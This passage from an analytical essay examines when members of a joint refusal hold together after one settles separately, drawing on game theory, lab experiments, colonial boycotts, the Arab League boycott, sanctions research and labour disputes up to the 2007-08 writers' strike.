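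In Karp and Sakamoto's own model, countries can reopen an agreement at any time, and nobody knows in advance which group the new talks will produce. If members are sure of quickly getting another good agreement, they abandon the one they have, each hoping to stay out of the next one. If they see no hope of another good agreement, they settle for a mediocre one. A large agreement lasts when members believe that a replacement is possible but hard to get. An exit then restarts negotiations, which may fail several times before producing a successful agreement. The historical record is compatible with this. Karp and Sakamoto cite a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements between 1800 and 2018 (including 512 amendments and 224 protocols), and some of these have many members and have reduced pollution considerably.

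A refusal resembles these treaties when each additional refuser adds to its effect, as in a boycott, but not when the buyer needs only one supplier.

### Threshold cascades

In a stag hunt, unlike in the treaty of ten, each exit makes the next more likely. The sociologist Granovetter modeled this process in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. In a joint refusal, a member's threshold is the number of others that must leave before it does.

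If a group has ten members with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the member with threshold 0 leaves unprompted. That exit is enough for the member with threshold 1 to leave, two exits are enough for the next, and so on until all ten have left. If the member with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first member would still leave, but nobody would follow. An observer who knew only the average level of commitment would see almost no difference between the two groups, even though the first loses all its members and the second loses only one.

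A small intervention can therefore have a very large effect. In the group that lost only one member, the opposed party can pay one of the two members with a threshold of 2 to leave, and the remaining eight will follow without being paid. Members can also use a small intervention to limit exits. If the member with threshold 5 in the original group promises to stay however many others leave, and keeps the promise, the cascade stops after five exits, and the four members that would have left after it also stay.

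Members rarely know one another's thresholds. The economist Kuran, writing about the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, argued that people hide their real views when expressing them is dangerous, so a regime can look secure until shortly before it falls. Companies have similar reasons to sound firmer than they are, so each member has to guess how close the others are to leaving. The February 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI employees described the fear this creates.

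Thresholds depend on what members expect of each other, and a well-known common standard can change those expectations. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, study officials who are ordered to violate people's rights and whose responses depend on what their colleagues are likely to do. If human rights laws make clear which orders are legitimate, and everyone knows that everyone else knows this, officials can be more confident that if they refuse, others will too.

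When members leave a joint refusal, the other side's threats against those who remain also become more credible. The economist Erturk argues that elites can weaken a ruler's threats by disobeying together, because this makes the threats harder to carry out. A buyer with five suppliers might be unable to blacklist all of them, but if four sign, it can easily blacklist the fifth, so a threat that was mostly bluff becomes real.

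### What an exit reveals

The other members also learn something when one leaves, and how much they learn depends on who left. Suppose B thinks the harm to members from holding out is equally likely to be large or small. B also thinks A has an 80 percent chance of signing if the harm is large and a 20 percent chance if it is small. When A signs, B should raise its estimate of the probability that the harm is large from 50 to 80 percent. If C has the same chances of signing, judges independently and also signs, B's estimate should rise to 94 percent. But if C signed only because A did, B learns nothing new about the harm and shouldn't count C's exit as a second opinion.

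Now suppose A was close to bankruptcy and had a 95 percent chance of signing if the cost was high and an 85 percent chance if it was low. Its exit raises B's estimate only to 53 percent. The exit of a member known to be desperate is therefore much less alarming than that of a rich one, even if both sign the same contract.

A's exit may also make B less confident in C's resolve. If A had sounded as determined as everyone else, its exit suggests that such statements are less reliable than B thought. While everyone was refusing, C gave up little by refusing too, so B could infer little from it. But if C is still refusing some months after A signed, B has better grounds for trusting it. The joint refusal may therefore be most at risk just after the first exit, at least when the members can see that nobody else has left.

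### When refusing becomes more valuable

Some members gain when a rival leaves. Suppose three developers compete for customers and recruits who prefer a company that has refused. That preference is worth 12 in total, split equally among the refusers. A contract with the opposed party is worth 5 to each developer that signs.

If all three refuse, each gets 4, so one of them does better by signing. The other two then get 6 each, which is more than the 5 they would get by following. The one that left would get only 4 if it came back. Two refusers therefore pass both parts of the stability test, and neither of them leaves. If one of the two did sign, the last refuser would get all 12 and have even less reason to sign.

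The opposed party can respond by penalizing the members that still refuse. A penalty of 2 on each refuser reduces the payoff for the two that remain from 6 to 4, and one of them signs. The last still gets 10, so it keeps refusing. Under these assumptions, the last refuser is the hardest to get to sign, whereas in a cascade it would be the easiest.

The reward depends on whether customers can tell who has refused. If they believe the signer's claim that its contract honours the original promise, they split their business among all three developers as before. The signer then gets 9 and the other two get 4 each, so both have a strong reason to copy it.

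### Weingast's ruler and two groups

The member with a side agreement might still help the others when the opposed party turns on them. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) examines a similar problem in politics. Citizens can restrain a ruler if they act together, but the ruler can violate the rights of some and reward others for tolerating it.

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to the game. If the ruler respects everyone's rights, the ruler gets 6 and groups A and B get 8 each. The ruler can instead take 6 from A, of which half is wasted, and give 1 of the remaining 3 to B. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The table shows the payoffs, in the order ruler, A, B, when the ruler targets A.

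| Ruler targets A | B accepts | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2, 8 |
| A resists | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

B gets 9 by accepting and either 8 or 7 by resisting, so it accepts. A can foresee this and doesn't protest, because a protest without B would fail and leave A worse off. If the ruler had taken from both groups instead, they would have been in a stag hunt, with 7 each if both resisted and 2 each if neither did. Taking from both would bring the ruler 12 if it worked, but it risks uniting the victims. Favouring B brings in only 8 but avoids that risk.

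Weingast's answer was to repeat the game. Suppose the groups agree to resist any violation together, and if either fails to, the other never helps it again and the ruler takes from both from then on. If B helps A, it gets 7 now and 8 in each later round. If it takes the bribe, it gets 9 now and 2 in each later round. By helping, B gives up 2 now and gains 6 in every later round, so it should help if its discount factor is at least 1/4. This is a low threshold, and if everyone expects the groups to meet it, the ruler never attempts a violation.

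Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can also react to earlier rounds. If B resists on A's behalf, the ruler can make B the next victim and offer A the bribe. B then has to hope that A will resist for B. If A doesn't, B gives up 9 a round and gets 7 once, then 1 for a failed protest, then 2 a round from then on. A purely selfish B won't take that risk. Even a B that dislikes the ruler's conduct enough to sacrifice some income will take it only if it is patient and fairly sure that A feels the same way.

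A developer that has made a side agreement may lose its special contract by defending its rivals, just as B loses the bribe. The parallel is incomplete because Weingast's ruler can always pick a new victim, while a buyer that depends on the favoured developer may be unable to turn on it.

### How often the favoured player helped

Cason and Mui tested the game on students at Monash University in Australia and Purdue University in the United States. Their analysis covers 522 people, including 144 from an earlier experiment. Participants played in threes, one as the leader and two as responders, and kept these roles for about 50 rounds. The instructions used neutral labels instead of words like "ruler" and "victim".

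In one version the computer formed new groups every round. In the others, groups stayed together for all 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or for an uncertain period with a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after each round. In some sessions of each version, the responders saw what the leader had done and could then tell each other whether they intended to resist. These messages were not binding, and the leader could not read them.

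The figures below cover round 21 onwards, by which point nearly all the leaders who took anything took it from one responder and rewarded the other. "Joint resistance" is the share of these attempts that both responders resisted.

| How long groups lasted | Leader took something, no messages | Leader took something, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
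|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Uncertain | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

Repeating the game without messages helped little. Leaders still took something in at least two-thirds of rounds, and in groups that played an uncertain number of rounds, the improvement over one-round groups was not statistically significant. The 7 in 8 chance of another round was far above Weingast's threshold of 1/4, so another round was likely enough to make joint resistance worthwhile, but the players mostly failed to coordinate on it.

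The victims resisted in roughly 30 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the version, and the favoured players in only about 10 to 30 percent. Resistance succeeded only if both resisted, so the favoured player was usually the one who prevented it. Still, some favoured players resisted on the victim's behalf, which a selfish player in a single round should never do.

Leaders often punished favoured players who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader ended up taking something in at least six rounds. Where only the favoured player had resisted in the first round, the leader made that player the next victim in eight games out of nine. Where both responders had resisted, the leader made the favoured player the next victim in ten out of thirteen. But resistance could also succeed. In 30 other games the leader tried to divide the responders and later mostly stopped,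 and in 26 of these the favoured player had resisted at some point. Cason and Mui picked out both sets of games by how they ended, so these counts can't give the odds a player faced when deciding whether to resist. A regression on all the repeated games does confirm that leaders were more likely to switch victims or stop after a favoured player resisted.

A statement of intention from the favoured player made a large difference. Adding up the four versions with messages gives the following totals.

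| Who said they would resist | Attempts by the leader | Both responders resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the favoured player | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

The favoured player promised to resist in about a third of cases, and joint resistance followed half of those promises. Without that promise it almost never happened, whatever the victim said. Part of this difference arose because players who already meant to resist were more likely to say so. Joint resistance was 8 to 17 percentage points higher in sessions with messages than in sessions without them, which is a better measure of the messages' effect. Results also varied widely between sessions. In the 50-round groups with messages, the joint resistance rate averaged 22 percent, but it was 89 percent in one session and 15 percent or less in the other five.

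The earlier *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) found that messages helped even strangers who met for a single round. Leaders took something from one-round groups with messages 75 percent of the time, not significantly different from the 67 percent for groups that spent 50 rounds together without messages.

A non-binding promise can work because it lets the other members avoid a pointless sacrifice. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, analyse groups in which success needs a minimum number of participants and each member knows only its own costs. Suppose three members must all hold out to gain 0.5 each, and each member's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If they decide separately, nobody holds out, because each discounts the benefit by the chance that the other two won't all hold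 out, and each member's reluctance makes the others more reluctant. If they first say whether they are willing, and go ahead only if all three are, then everyone with a cost below 0.5 can safely say yes, and the group succeeds one time in eight.

Cason and Mui also ran eight-round sessions without messages in which the computer reshuffled the responders' labels every round, so leaders could not tell who had resisted before. Favoured players resisted 30 percent of the time, up from 13 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 percent. Fear of becoming the next victim had evidently kept many of them from helping. Private messages reduce this danger because the leader sees only the resistance, not the messages. Cason and Mui note that this gives leaders a reason to monitor what subordinates say to one another.

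## What happened to political boycotts when one party settled?

The students in these experiments stood to lose only a few dollars and could help each other only by resisting. Members of a political boycott can lose their livelihoods, but they have months to watch one another, and they can stop trading with any member who leaves.

### The American boycott of British goods

In 1767 Parliament put duties on the glass, lead, paint, paper and tea that Britain's American colonies imported. Colonial merchants responded to these Townshend duties with non-importation, a refusal to order most British goods until Parliament repealed the duties. An attempt in the spring of 1768 to form a single league of Boston, New York and Philadelphia merchants failed, according to *The Colonial Merchants and the American Revolution, 1763-1776* (Schlesinger, 1917), and each city drew up its own agreement. Boston's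 merchants signed theirs that August. By November 1769, all thirteen colonies except New Hampshire had joined or declared their sympathy, according to *The Boston Merchants and the Non-Importation Movement* (Andrews, 1917).

The colonies' boycott agreements differed. Maryland's allowed imports of coarse woollens, which Philadelphia's banned, so Philadelphia's merchants lost much of their trade with the Indians to Maryland. The cities also disagreed about what would count as success. Boston wanted Parliament to repeal the revenue acts of 1764 and 1766 as well as the Townshend duties. Merchants in New York and Philadelphia had already told their British suppliers to ship goods as soon as the Townshend duties were repealed, and in November 1769 Boston's merchants adopted the same plan to stay aligned with them.

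Members also doubted one another. In April 1769 Boston's merchants reported that only nine of 211 had imported anything. John Mein, a Boston printer who refused to join, later published the cargo lists of ships arriving from Britain and distributed thousands of copies throughout the colonies. Andrews accepts that some of Mein's figures may have been wrong, but thinks it mattered more that New York's merchants believed them. They had stopped importing themselves, and now suspected Boston of importing while pretending to refuse.

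Trade figures show that the colonies shared the burden of the boycott unevenly. In 1769 imports from Britain fell heavily in New England, New York and Pennsylvania. They rose slightly in Maryland and Virginia, and by a third in the Carolinas. Georgia's rose from £56,000 to £58,000. Some of the goods entering open ports then went on to the closed ones.

In April 1770 the colonists learned that Parliament was repealing every Townshend duty except the one on tea. Britain lost little revenue by this. From 1768 to 1770 the Massachusetts ports paid £5,524 in duty on tea and only £1,021 on glass, lead and painters' colours, according to *only tax on tea retained* (Boston 1775, 2023), a history blog post. Leaving out paper, tea accounted for 84 percent of the Townshend revenue in both Massachusetts and Philadelphia, and 88 percent in New York. According to a historian cited in *Before Lexington*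 (Conser, McCarthy and colleagues, 2016), Lord North, the prime minister, defended the repeal less as a concession than as a well-timed way to divide the colonists.

The repeal applied in every port and North had not negotiated with any one colony, so strictly speaking nobody had made a side agreement. Each city had to decide whether to keep refusing British goods over the tea duty alone. New York was the first large port to accept the concession.

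New York's merchants had tried to leave the boycott together with the others. In June they invited the other northern colonies to a conference at Norwalk, Connecticut, to agree on one policy so that no colony would take the blame alone. Boston and Philadelphia declined. New York's merchants then held a house-to-house poll and, on 9 July, a second, ward-by-ward vote, which favoured importing everything except tea. Opponents objected that only about 1,100 of 4,000 citizens had taken part. The merchants had arranged for the mail ship to wait for the result, and it sailed with their orders. The concession was open to everyone, but the merchants had good reason to hurry because, as Boston 1775's *Non-Importation to the End* (2020) points out, New Yorkers would be the first to profit from the pent-up demand for British goods.

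| Port | Returned to importing, 1770 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Albany | May | Resumed the boycott within weeks, on learning that Boston and New York were holding |
| Newport | May | Other ports stopped trading with it; renewed the boycott in August |
| New York | 9 July | Other towns stopped trading with it; went on importing |
| Philadelphia | 20 September | Went on importing |
| Boston | 11 October | Went on importing |
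| Charleston | 13 December | Went on importing |

The other ports punished Newport and New York in the same way, but only Newport rejoined the boycott. Newport depended heavily on coastal trade with the other colonies. A Philadelphia merchant predicted, in Schlesinger's paraphrase, that for every penny Newport's merchants gained on British cloth they might lose a pound on that trade, and by early July the leading ports of eight provinces had stopped trading with Newport. New York was much larger, and its orders were already at sea when the other towns voted to punish it. The merchants who were supposed to punish New York were also losing customers to it.

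Philadelphia's importers had tried to end their agreement in May and failed. According to a letter from the city's merchant committee, New York's exit encouraged them. Some of them argued that the boycott could no longer hurt British merchants and that it left Pennsylvania's traders at New York's mercy. New York's exit had made the boycott less effective and more harmful to those who kept it, as in a threshold cascade. Boston's merchants reasoned in much the same way once both cities were importing, as Boston 1775's *Considering the Non-importation Agreement to be broke* (2020) explains. In September they had proposed a conference of the kind they rejected in June, but Philadelphia's merchants had already decided.

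The boycott would probably have lasted longer if New York had stayed, but perhaps not much longer. Andrews thinks it ended mainly because merchants were satisfied with the partial repeal and unwilling to lose more money over tea. It's also unclear how much pressure Britain was under. Conser and colleagues report that British trade in 1769 was at its lowest in a decade, and that England's tea exports fell from 1.85 million pounds by weight in 1768 to 0.85 million in 1770. But sales to Germany, Holland and Portugal had fallen too, and many British textile makers were doing well. If the boycott was already too weak to persuade Parliament, New York gave up less by leaving than its critics supposed.

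The merchants bore most of the cost of the boycott, and they could also end it. Only 135 of Philadelphia's subscribers came to the meeting on 20 September, and they refused to put the question to the city's other inhabitants. Within days a mass meeting voted, with one dissent, for the position the merchants had rejected. Connecticut's farmers remained enthusiastic throughout. They imported nothing directly from Britain, and the boycott raised the price of what they grew.

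### What the Continental Association changed

The colonies tried again four years later, after Parliament punished Massachusetts for the Boston Tea Party. Delegates from twelve colonies met in Philadelphia as the First Continental Congress, and in October 1774 they adopted the Continental Association, which banned British imports from 1 December. The colonies now shared one agreement that named the acts Parliament had to repeal before the boycott would end, so each port no longer decided for itself whether a partial repeal was enough.

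Voters in every county, city and town were to elect a committee to watch how people behaved. If a committee found a violation, it would publish the offender's name in the newspaper, and everyone else would stop dealing with that person. The members also promised not to trade with any North American colony that stayed out of the Association or later broke it.

Some of these measures had been used before. Boston's merchants had printed the names of eight importing firms in 1769, and colonial ports had boycotted Newport, New York and Georgia in 1770. But in 1770 each town decided whether to punish a port only after it had left, whereas in 1774 the colonies promised in advance to do so. Under the Association, merchants also no longer decided when to stop. Conser and colleagues write that many delegates were willing to try non-importation again with popular local bodies in charge. Andrews drew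 nearly the opposite lesson from 1770, that the merchants would have succeeded if radicals had not taken over and ruled out compromise. The two views partly reflect different aims, since many merchants would have settled for relief from trade duties, while the radicals also wanted Parliament to give up its claim to tax the colonies.

North tried to divide the members again in February 1775. He made each colony a separate offer to stop taxing it if it raised its own contribution to defence and government. None of the members accepted.

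England sent the colonies goods worth £2,953,000 in 1774. In 1775 the figure was £226,000, of which £87,000 went to Boston, where the British army was in control for much of the year, and £127,000 to Georgia, which joined the Association only later. The rest of the colonies received about £12,000. The committees weren't responsible for the whole fall, because the war began in April, less than five months after the new rules took effect, and gave people other reasons not to trade with Britain.

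### Egypt and the Arab League's boycott of Israel

The Arab League adopted a boycott of Jewish businesses in Palestine in December 1945 and continued it against Israel after 1948. Under the primary boycott, members refuse to trade with Israel. The League later added a secondary boycott of foreign companies that do business with Israel and a tertiary boycott of companies that deal with blacklisted companies.

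On 26 March 1979 Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel, agreeing to end its boycott in return for the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967. This side agreement was open only to Egypt, since no other League member had a claim to the Sinai. The League had resolved in 1950 to expel any member that made a separate peace with Israel. Five days after Egypt signed, the other members met in Baghdad, suspended Egypt and decided to move the League's headquarters from Cairo to Tunis. Nearly all of them broke off diplomatic relations with Egypt, though Oman, Sudan and Somalia did not.

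Egypt signed the treaty despite the threat and kept to it after the threat was carried out. The League readmitted Egypt in May 1989 even though the treaty was still in force, and the headquarters later returned to Cairo.

The other members kept the boycott, at least officially, and for more than a decade none of them made a lasting peace. Lebanon signed an agreement with Israel in 1983, but it soon failed. The boycott began to weaken more widely after the Palestine Liberation Organization reached its own agreement with Israel in 1993. In September 1994 the six Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, announced that they would stop enforcing the secondary and tertiary boycotts but keep the ban on direct trade. Jordan made peace the following month. Syria and Lebanon continued to apply the boycott strictly, while several North African members did little to enforce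 it. The United Arab Emirates repealed its boycott law only in 2020, the year it and Bahrain established relations with Israel.

Egypt's punishment probably does not explain why no other Arab government followed it for years, though all of them could see what had happened. If fear of suspension had been holding them in place, some would likely have left soon after 1989, when Egypt got its seat back without giving anything up. None did until the Palestinians, on whose behalf the members said they were refusing, had settled for themselves. The other governments also had no offer like Egypt's to turn down. Syria wanted the Golan Heights back, but Israel had extended its own law to them in 1981.

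Most members also lost little by refusing to trade with Israel, because they had never traded with it much. The secondary boycott was more of a burden, because it put them at odds with foreign companies whose goods and investment they wanted, and the Gulf states gave it up first. My guess is that the punishment made leaving somewhat less attractive, but that having little to lose and no comparable offer did more to keep the others in. It's hard to be more precise without a similar boycott in which the first member to leave went unpunished.

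Egypt mattered less to the boycott than to the military side of the conflict. The other states had little prospect of defeating Israel in a war without Egypt's army, but each could still refuse to trade. The boycott therefore kept most of its members long after Egypt left, although it never achieved its aims.

### Do sanctions work better with more members?

There have been enough international sanctions to study statistically, and some involved a side agreement in the full sense. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) describes the American grain embargo. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter restricted grain sales to it. Eight days after the announcement, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community pledged to limit their own sales and not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina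 25 percent above the market price. Argentina withdrew its pledge, and in April 1980 it signed a five-year supply deal. Australia and then Canada began selling more, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

Argentina's price is closer to what first buyers demanded in the laboratory than to the token sum that the theory of sequential offers predicts. The later exits fit an argument that Drezner takes from Lisa Martin's 1992 book *Coercive Cooperation*. In that argument, each country gains more from joining sanctions when more of the others have joined, as in a stag hunt, so a coalition can collapse as quickly as it formed. Reagan had also promised during the election campaign to lift the embargo, so Argentina wasn't the only cause of its end.

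To see whether such fragility is common, Drezner used a list of sanctions from 1914 to 1990 compiled by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. The leading country had no help in 61 of the 110 cases and a lot of help in only ten. Earlier researchers were surprised to find that sanctions with more international cooperation succeeded no more often, and perhaps less often. But larger coalitions cost the target an average of 3.6 percent of its national income, compared with 1 percent when one country acted alone. Secret trading by coalition members therefore doesn't seem to explain the poor results.

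Drezner found that the effect of cooperation between countries imposing sanctions depended on whether an international organisation, such as the United Nations, had called for the sanctions or enforced them. Without that involvement, more cooperation was associated with significantly smaller concessions from the target. His explanation is that a target facing an informal coalition expects some members to give up, so it waits. A single country's sanctions do less damage, but the target has less reason to expect them to collapse.

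Drezner concludes that coalitions with an organisation's backing do better than a country acting alone, but the published coefficients support this less strongly than he suggests. They place each case on a scale of success, where one point is one standard deviation of the variation the model leaves unexplained. For the same economic damage, a coalition with the most cooperation scores about 1.8 points higher with an organisation's backing than without it, but the backed coalition scores only about 0.2 points higher than a country acting alone. That second gap is about 0.5 points if the outcome is the size of the concession. Large coalitions usually do more damage, which raises their scores somewhat. Still, only 24 cases had an organisation's backing, and the evidence that backing makes a coalition less fragile is much stronger than the evidence that a backed coalition does better than a country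 acting alone.

An organisation could hold a coalition together by compensating the members that suffer most, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. It could also hold regular meetings where members reassure one another, and a government under pressure at home could say that it has to honour a joint decision. Drezner considers punishment less important because members may not carry out their threats. The Arab League carried out its threats against Egypt but gained little from Egypt in return.

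Miers and Morgan proposed another explanation in 2002, based on the number of demands. Suppose two countries sanction a third to make it stop a weapons programme and release political prisoners. If one cares mostly about the weapons and the other mostly about the prisoners, the target can release the prisoners and hope that the second country loses interest. The target then divides the coalition with a policy concession instead of a bribe. This is harder when there is only one demand, because a concession that pleases one country usually pleases the other too. An organisation that commits both countries to the full list of demands can also prevent it. The American boycott had this weakness in 1770, when Parliament met enough of New York's demands to satisfy its merchants but not enough of Boston's.

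Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, re-examined the question using a newer dataset, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). In these data, sanctions by several countries succeeded more often than sanctions by one, the reverse of the pattern in the older list. Bapat and Morgan also found support for the idea that the number of issues and the involvement of an institution matter. Results from both datasets therefore suggest that an organising institution helps.

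The period may also matter. Cato Unbound gives counts from an updated version of the Hufbauer list and shows American sanctions separately. The success rates below come from subtracting the cases in which the United States acted alone from all American cases.

| American sanctions | 1914–1969 | 1970–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 of 19 (53%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
| With other countries | 7 of 17 (41%) | 25 of 57 (44%) |

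In the earlier period the United States did a little better alone, though with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Since 1970 it has succeeded more than twice as often with partners as alone, possibly because targets now find it easier to replace American trade with trade from other countries. But these are raw counts, and the United States may have acted alone more often when its demands were unpopular or unlikely to succeed.

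Newer data on sanctions overall show a similar pattern. The New York Times (2022) reported that about 35 percent of the aims recorded in the Global Sanctions Database were completely achieved. Two of the researchers who produced that figure cautioned that judging aims and outcomes is partly subjective.

### Exits that leave no mark

Boycotts that collapsed after one party left are easier to find than boycotts that survived. Historians write about New York's exit in 1770 because the boycott ended soon afterwards, but Albany and Newport had left two months earlier and the boycott survived both exits. Georgia's merchants hardly stopped importing at all. Looking only at New York would make a single exit seem fatal, even though two of the three exits from May to July did little lasting damage. The grain embargo is famous for the same reason, and a search for side agreements will turn up many more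 cases like it than cases in which one country made a deal and the rest took no notice.

Sanctions data have a related gap. Hufbauer's list consists mainly of sanctions that governments imposed. If a coalition is so solid that the target gives in to a threat, the list may omit it, and the coalitions that remain will look weaker than coalitions in general. TIES includes threats, which may partly explain why Bapat and Morgan reached a different result.

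Countries might also seek partners mainly for the hardest disputes, which would make cooperation look harmful when it isn't. Drezner checked for this and found no significant link between cooperation and territorial disputes or hostile relations, but those are only rough signs of how hard a dispute is. The apparent benefit of organisations could be overstated, because governments may find it easier to get the United Nations to back sanctions they already firmly agree on, and such a coalition might have held together without it.

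A more basic difficulty is that neither Drezner's measure of cooperation nor the success rates show what the other members do after one settles. Drezner's measure records what countries committed to at the start, so the grain embargo counts as a case of relatively high cooperation even though every member gave up. The success rates show whether the target conceded, but a target can hold out even if no member leaves the coalition. To estimate how often one exit leads to others, researchers would have to list coalitions when they form, record the date and terms of every departure, and follow the remaining members whether or not the sanctions worked.

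## Can one member's separate settlement help the group? Evidence from strikes and lockouts

Labour disputes provide a better record of separate settlements than boycotts or sanctions do, because unions usually announce which employers have signed while the others are still refusing. In many of these disputes, competing companies negotiate a single contract with a union, a practice called multi-employer bargaining. When the companies jointly reject the union's demands, they are the members of a joint refusal and the union is the opposed party.

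The union can respond with a whipsaw strike, which targets one company at a time. The struck company loses customers to rivals that are still open, so it has a reason to settle quickly. In pattern bargaining, one settlement becomes the model for the rest. *The AMPTP Playbook Won’t Work* (2023), a letter from the Writers Guild of America to its members, says that Hollywood's unions used to pick one employer, get a good deal from it and make the other studios follow. The studios formed the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) in the 1980s to stop this.

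### Two linen disputes

The main American ruling on whipsaw strikes is the Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Truck Drivers Local Union No. 449* (1957), which lawyers call Buffalo Linen. Eight linen suppliers around Buffalo, New York, had bargained jointly with the truck drivers' union for about 13 years. In May 1953, during talks on a new contract, the union struck one of them, Frontier Linen Supply. The next day the other seven laid off their drivers and promised to recall them when the strike ended. A week later the union and all eight companies agreed on a contract.

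By closing, the seven gave up the chance to take business from Frontier, which removed much of Frontier's reason to settle alone. Employers can also support a struck member with strike insurance. The union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces bargaining law. The Board sided with the employers because it thought the strike against Frontier carried an implicit threat to make the others give in one by one. An appeals court would have allowed the lockout only if the employers faced unusual economic hardship, but the Supreme Court agreed with the Board that employers could use a temporary lockout to keep their group from breaking up. It noted that small employers bargain together to match a large union's strength and to avoid competing on unequal terms.

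A lockout helps a member under pressure but doesn't stop one that wants to leave, which was the problem in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Charles D. Bonanno Linen Service, Inc. v. NLRB* (1982). In 1975 ten New England linen companies reached a deadlock with their drivers' union, which wanted commission instead of hourly pay. The union struck Bonanno, and most of the others locked out their drivers. Two employers met the union secretly, without result. After five months Bonanno, which had hired permanent replacements, announced that it was leaving the group. The others ended the lockout and resumed negotiations. In April 1976 the union gave up on commission and accepted a revised hourly rate, then insisted that the contract bound Bonanno too.

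The Court agreed by five votes to four. Under the Board's rules, an employer could leave the group freely before negotiations began. After that, it needed mutual consent or unusual circumstances, such as extreme financial pressure. A deadlock was not enough, because an employer could provoke one to escape a contract it expected to dislike.

Nobody in the Bonanno dispute had made a side agreement, but several appeals courts had argued that employers should be free to leave the group when talks deadlocked, partly because the union could then sign interim agreements with some of them. The Supreme Court answered with the Board's distinction between interim and separate final agreements. Under an interim agreement, a company operates on terms it has settled with the union until the group reaches its own contract, which then replaces those terms. The Board considered such a company still part of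 the group because it would end up with the same contract as everyone else. A separate final agreement stays in force whatever the group decides. The Board held that such agreements could break up the group and free the remaining employers to leave, and that a union and an employer who used one to escape the group's contract were both breaking the law.

Chief Justice Burger, dissenting, denied that an employer with an interim agreement has the same stake in a settlement as the others. Suppose the union's terms cost it an extra 3 a week, but it takes 5 a week in business from rivals that are still closed, so it gains 2 for every week the dispute lasts. It cares as much as the others about the terms of the final contract, but would like it to come later. Burger expected employers to be reluctant to stay in a group whose members could profit in this way.

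Justice O'Connor, also dissenting, thought the effect depended on the case. A deal with an employer of 40 percent of the workforce could break up a group, while a deal with an employer of 2 percent might hardly matter. She expected the most damage in highly competitive industries that rely on skilled workers and repeat customers.

The Board didn't always apply its distinction strictly. Burger cited a 1979 case in which two of a group's 14 members, which together employed 42 percent of its workers, had left with the union's consent and signed permanent contracts. The Board still refused to let another member leave.

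The ruling is weak evidence that interim agreements keep groups together. The majority decided only that the Board's view was reasonable and conceded that Burger "may be quite right". The Board cited one dispute in which an interim agreement had not weakened the employers' resolve, and another in which the final contract suited the employers better than the interim agreements had.

Burger also thought Bonanno's departure had helped the others by getting talks moving again. But the others took another five months to settle, so the connection is weak, and Bonanno had left without a deal they could copy.

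### The writers' strike of 2007–08

Hollywood's writers went on strike in November 2007, mainly over payment for work shown online. Talks with the AMPTP, which bargains for the studios, collapsed on 7 December. Three weeks later the Writers Guild signed an agreement with Worldwide Pants, the company that produced David Letterman's and Craig Ferguson's late-night shows. Both shows came back with their writers, while Jay Leno, Conan O'Brien and other hosts had to return without theirs. World Screen's *Writers Guild Seeks Further Individual Deals with Studios* reports that the guild's leaders said the deal would put competing companies at a disadvantage and show that the guild's proposals were affordable.

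The guild posted the contract online and signed a "virtually identical" one with United Artists, according to *The AMPTP Can't Handle The Truth* (Writer's Digest, 2008). Lionsgate, Marvel and the Weinstein Company followed, and a WGA East press release brings the number of signers to at least 13.

The studios disputed how much these deals mattered. The AMPTP (2007) accused the guild of misrepresenting Worldwide Pants as an AMPTP member. It added that Letterman's company made no reality or animated shows, so a deal with it could not settle the guild's demands to represent people working on them. Rotten Tomatoes' *Lionsgate, Marvel, RKO Reach Agreements With Writers Guild* (2008) quotes an AMPTP statement, made after Lionsgate and Marvel signed, that called the deals "meaningless" because an industry-wide contract would soon replace them.

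That objection shows that interim agreements have a drawback for a union. A company that expects to pay the union's rates for only a few weeks can sign without leaving its group for good. But for the same reason, its signature is poor evidence that it could afford those rates for the three years of a normal contract.

The guild also did not offer the terms to everyone. Dick Clark Productions said that it had repeatedly asked for an agreement like Letterman's so that it could produce the Golden Globes, and that the guild had refused (Los Angeles Times, *‘WGA has refused to bargain with us in good faith’*, 2008). The guild had described its picket line at the Golden Globes as essential, and it would have lost that leverage by signing. CBR's *WGA Strike* reported that some writers resented seeing colleagues go back to work while they stayed on the picket line. The guild replied that the deals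 would shorten the strike.

The large studios kept negotiating as a group. On 17 January 2008, three weeks after the Letterman deal, they settled with the Directors Guild rather than the writers. In *Joint Statement* (Chernin, Grey and colleagues, 2008), the heads of eight studios called this settlement "an important precedent" and invited the writers to informal talks, which led to a contract in February. The screenwriter John August acknowledged the complaint that the directors had got nearly as much without striking, but answered that the directors had leverage because the writers were on strike.

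### The actors' strike of 2023

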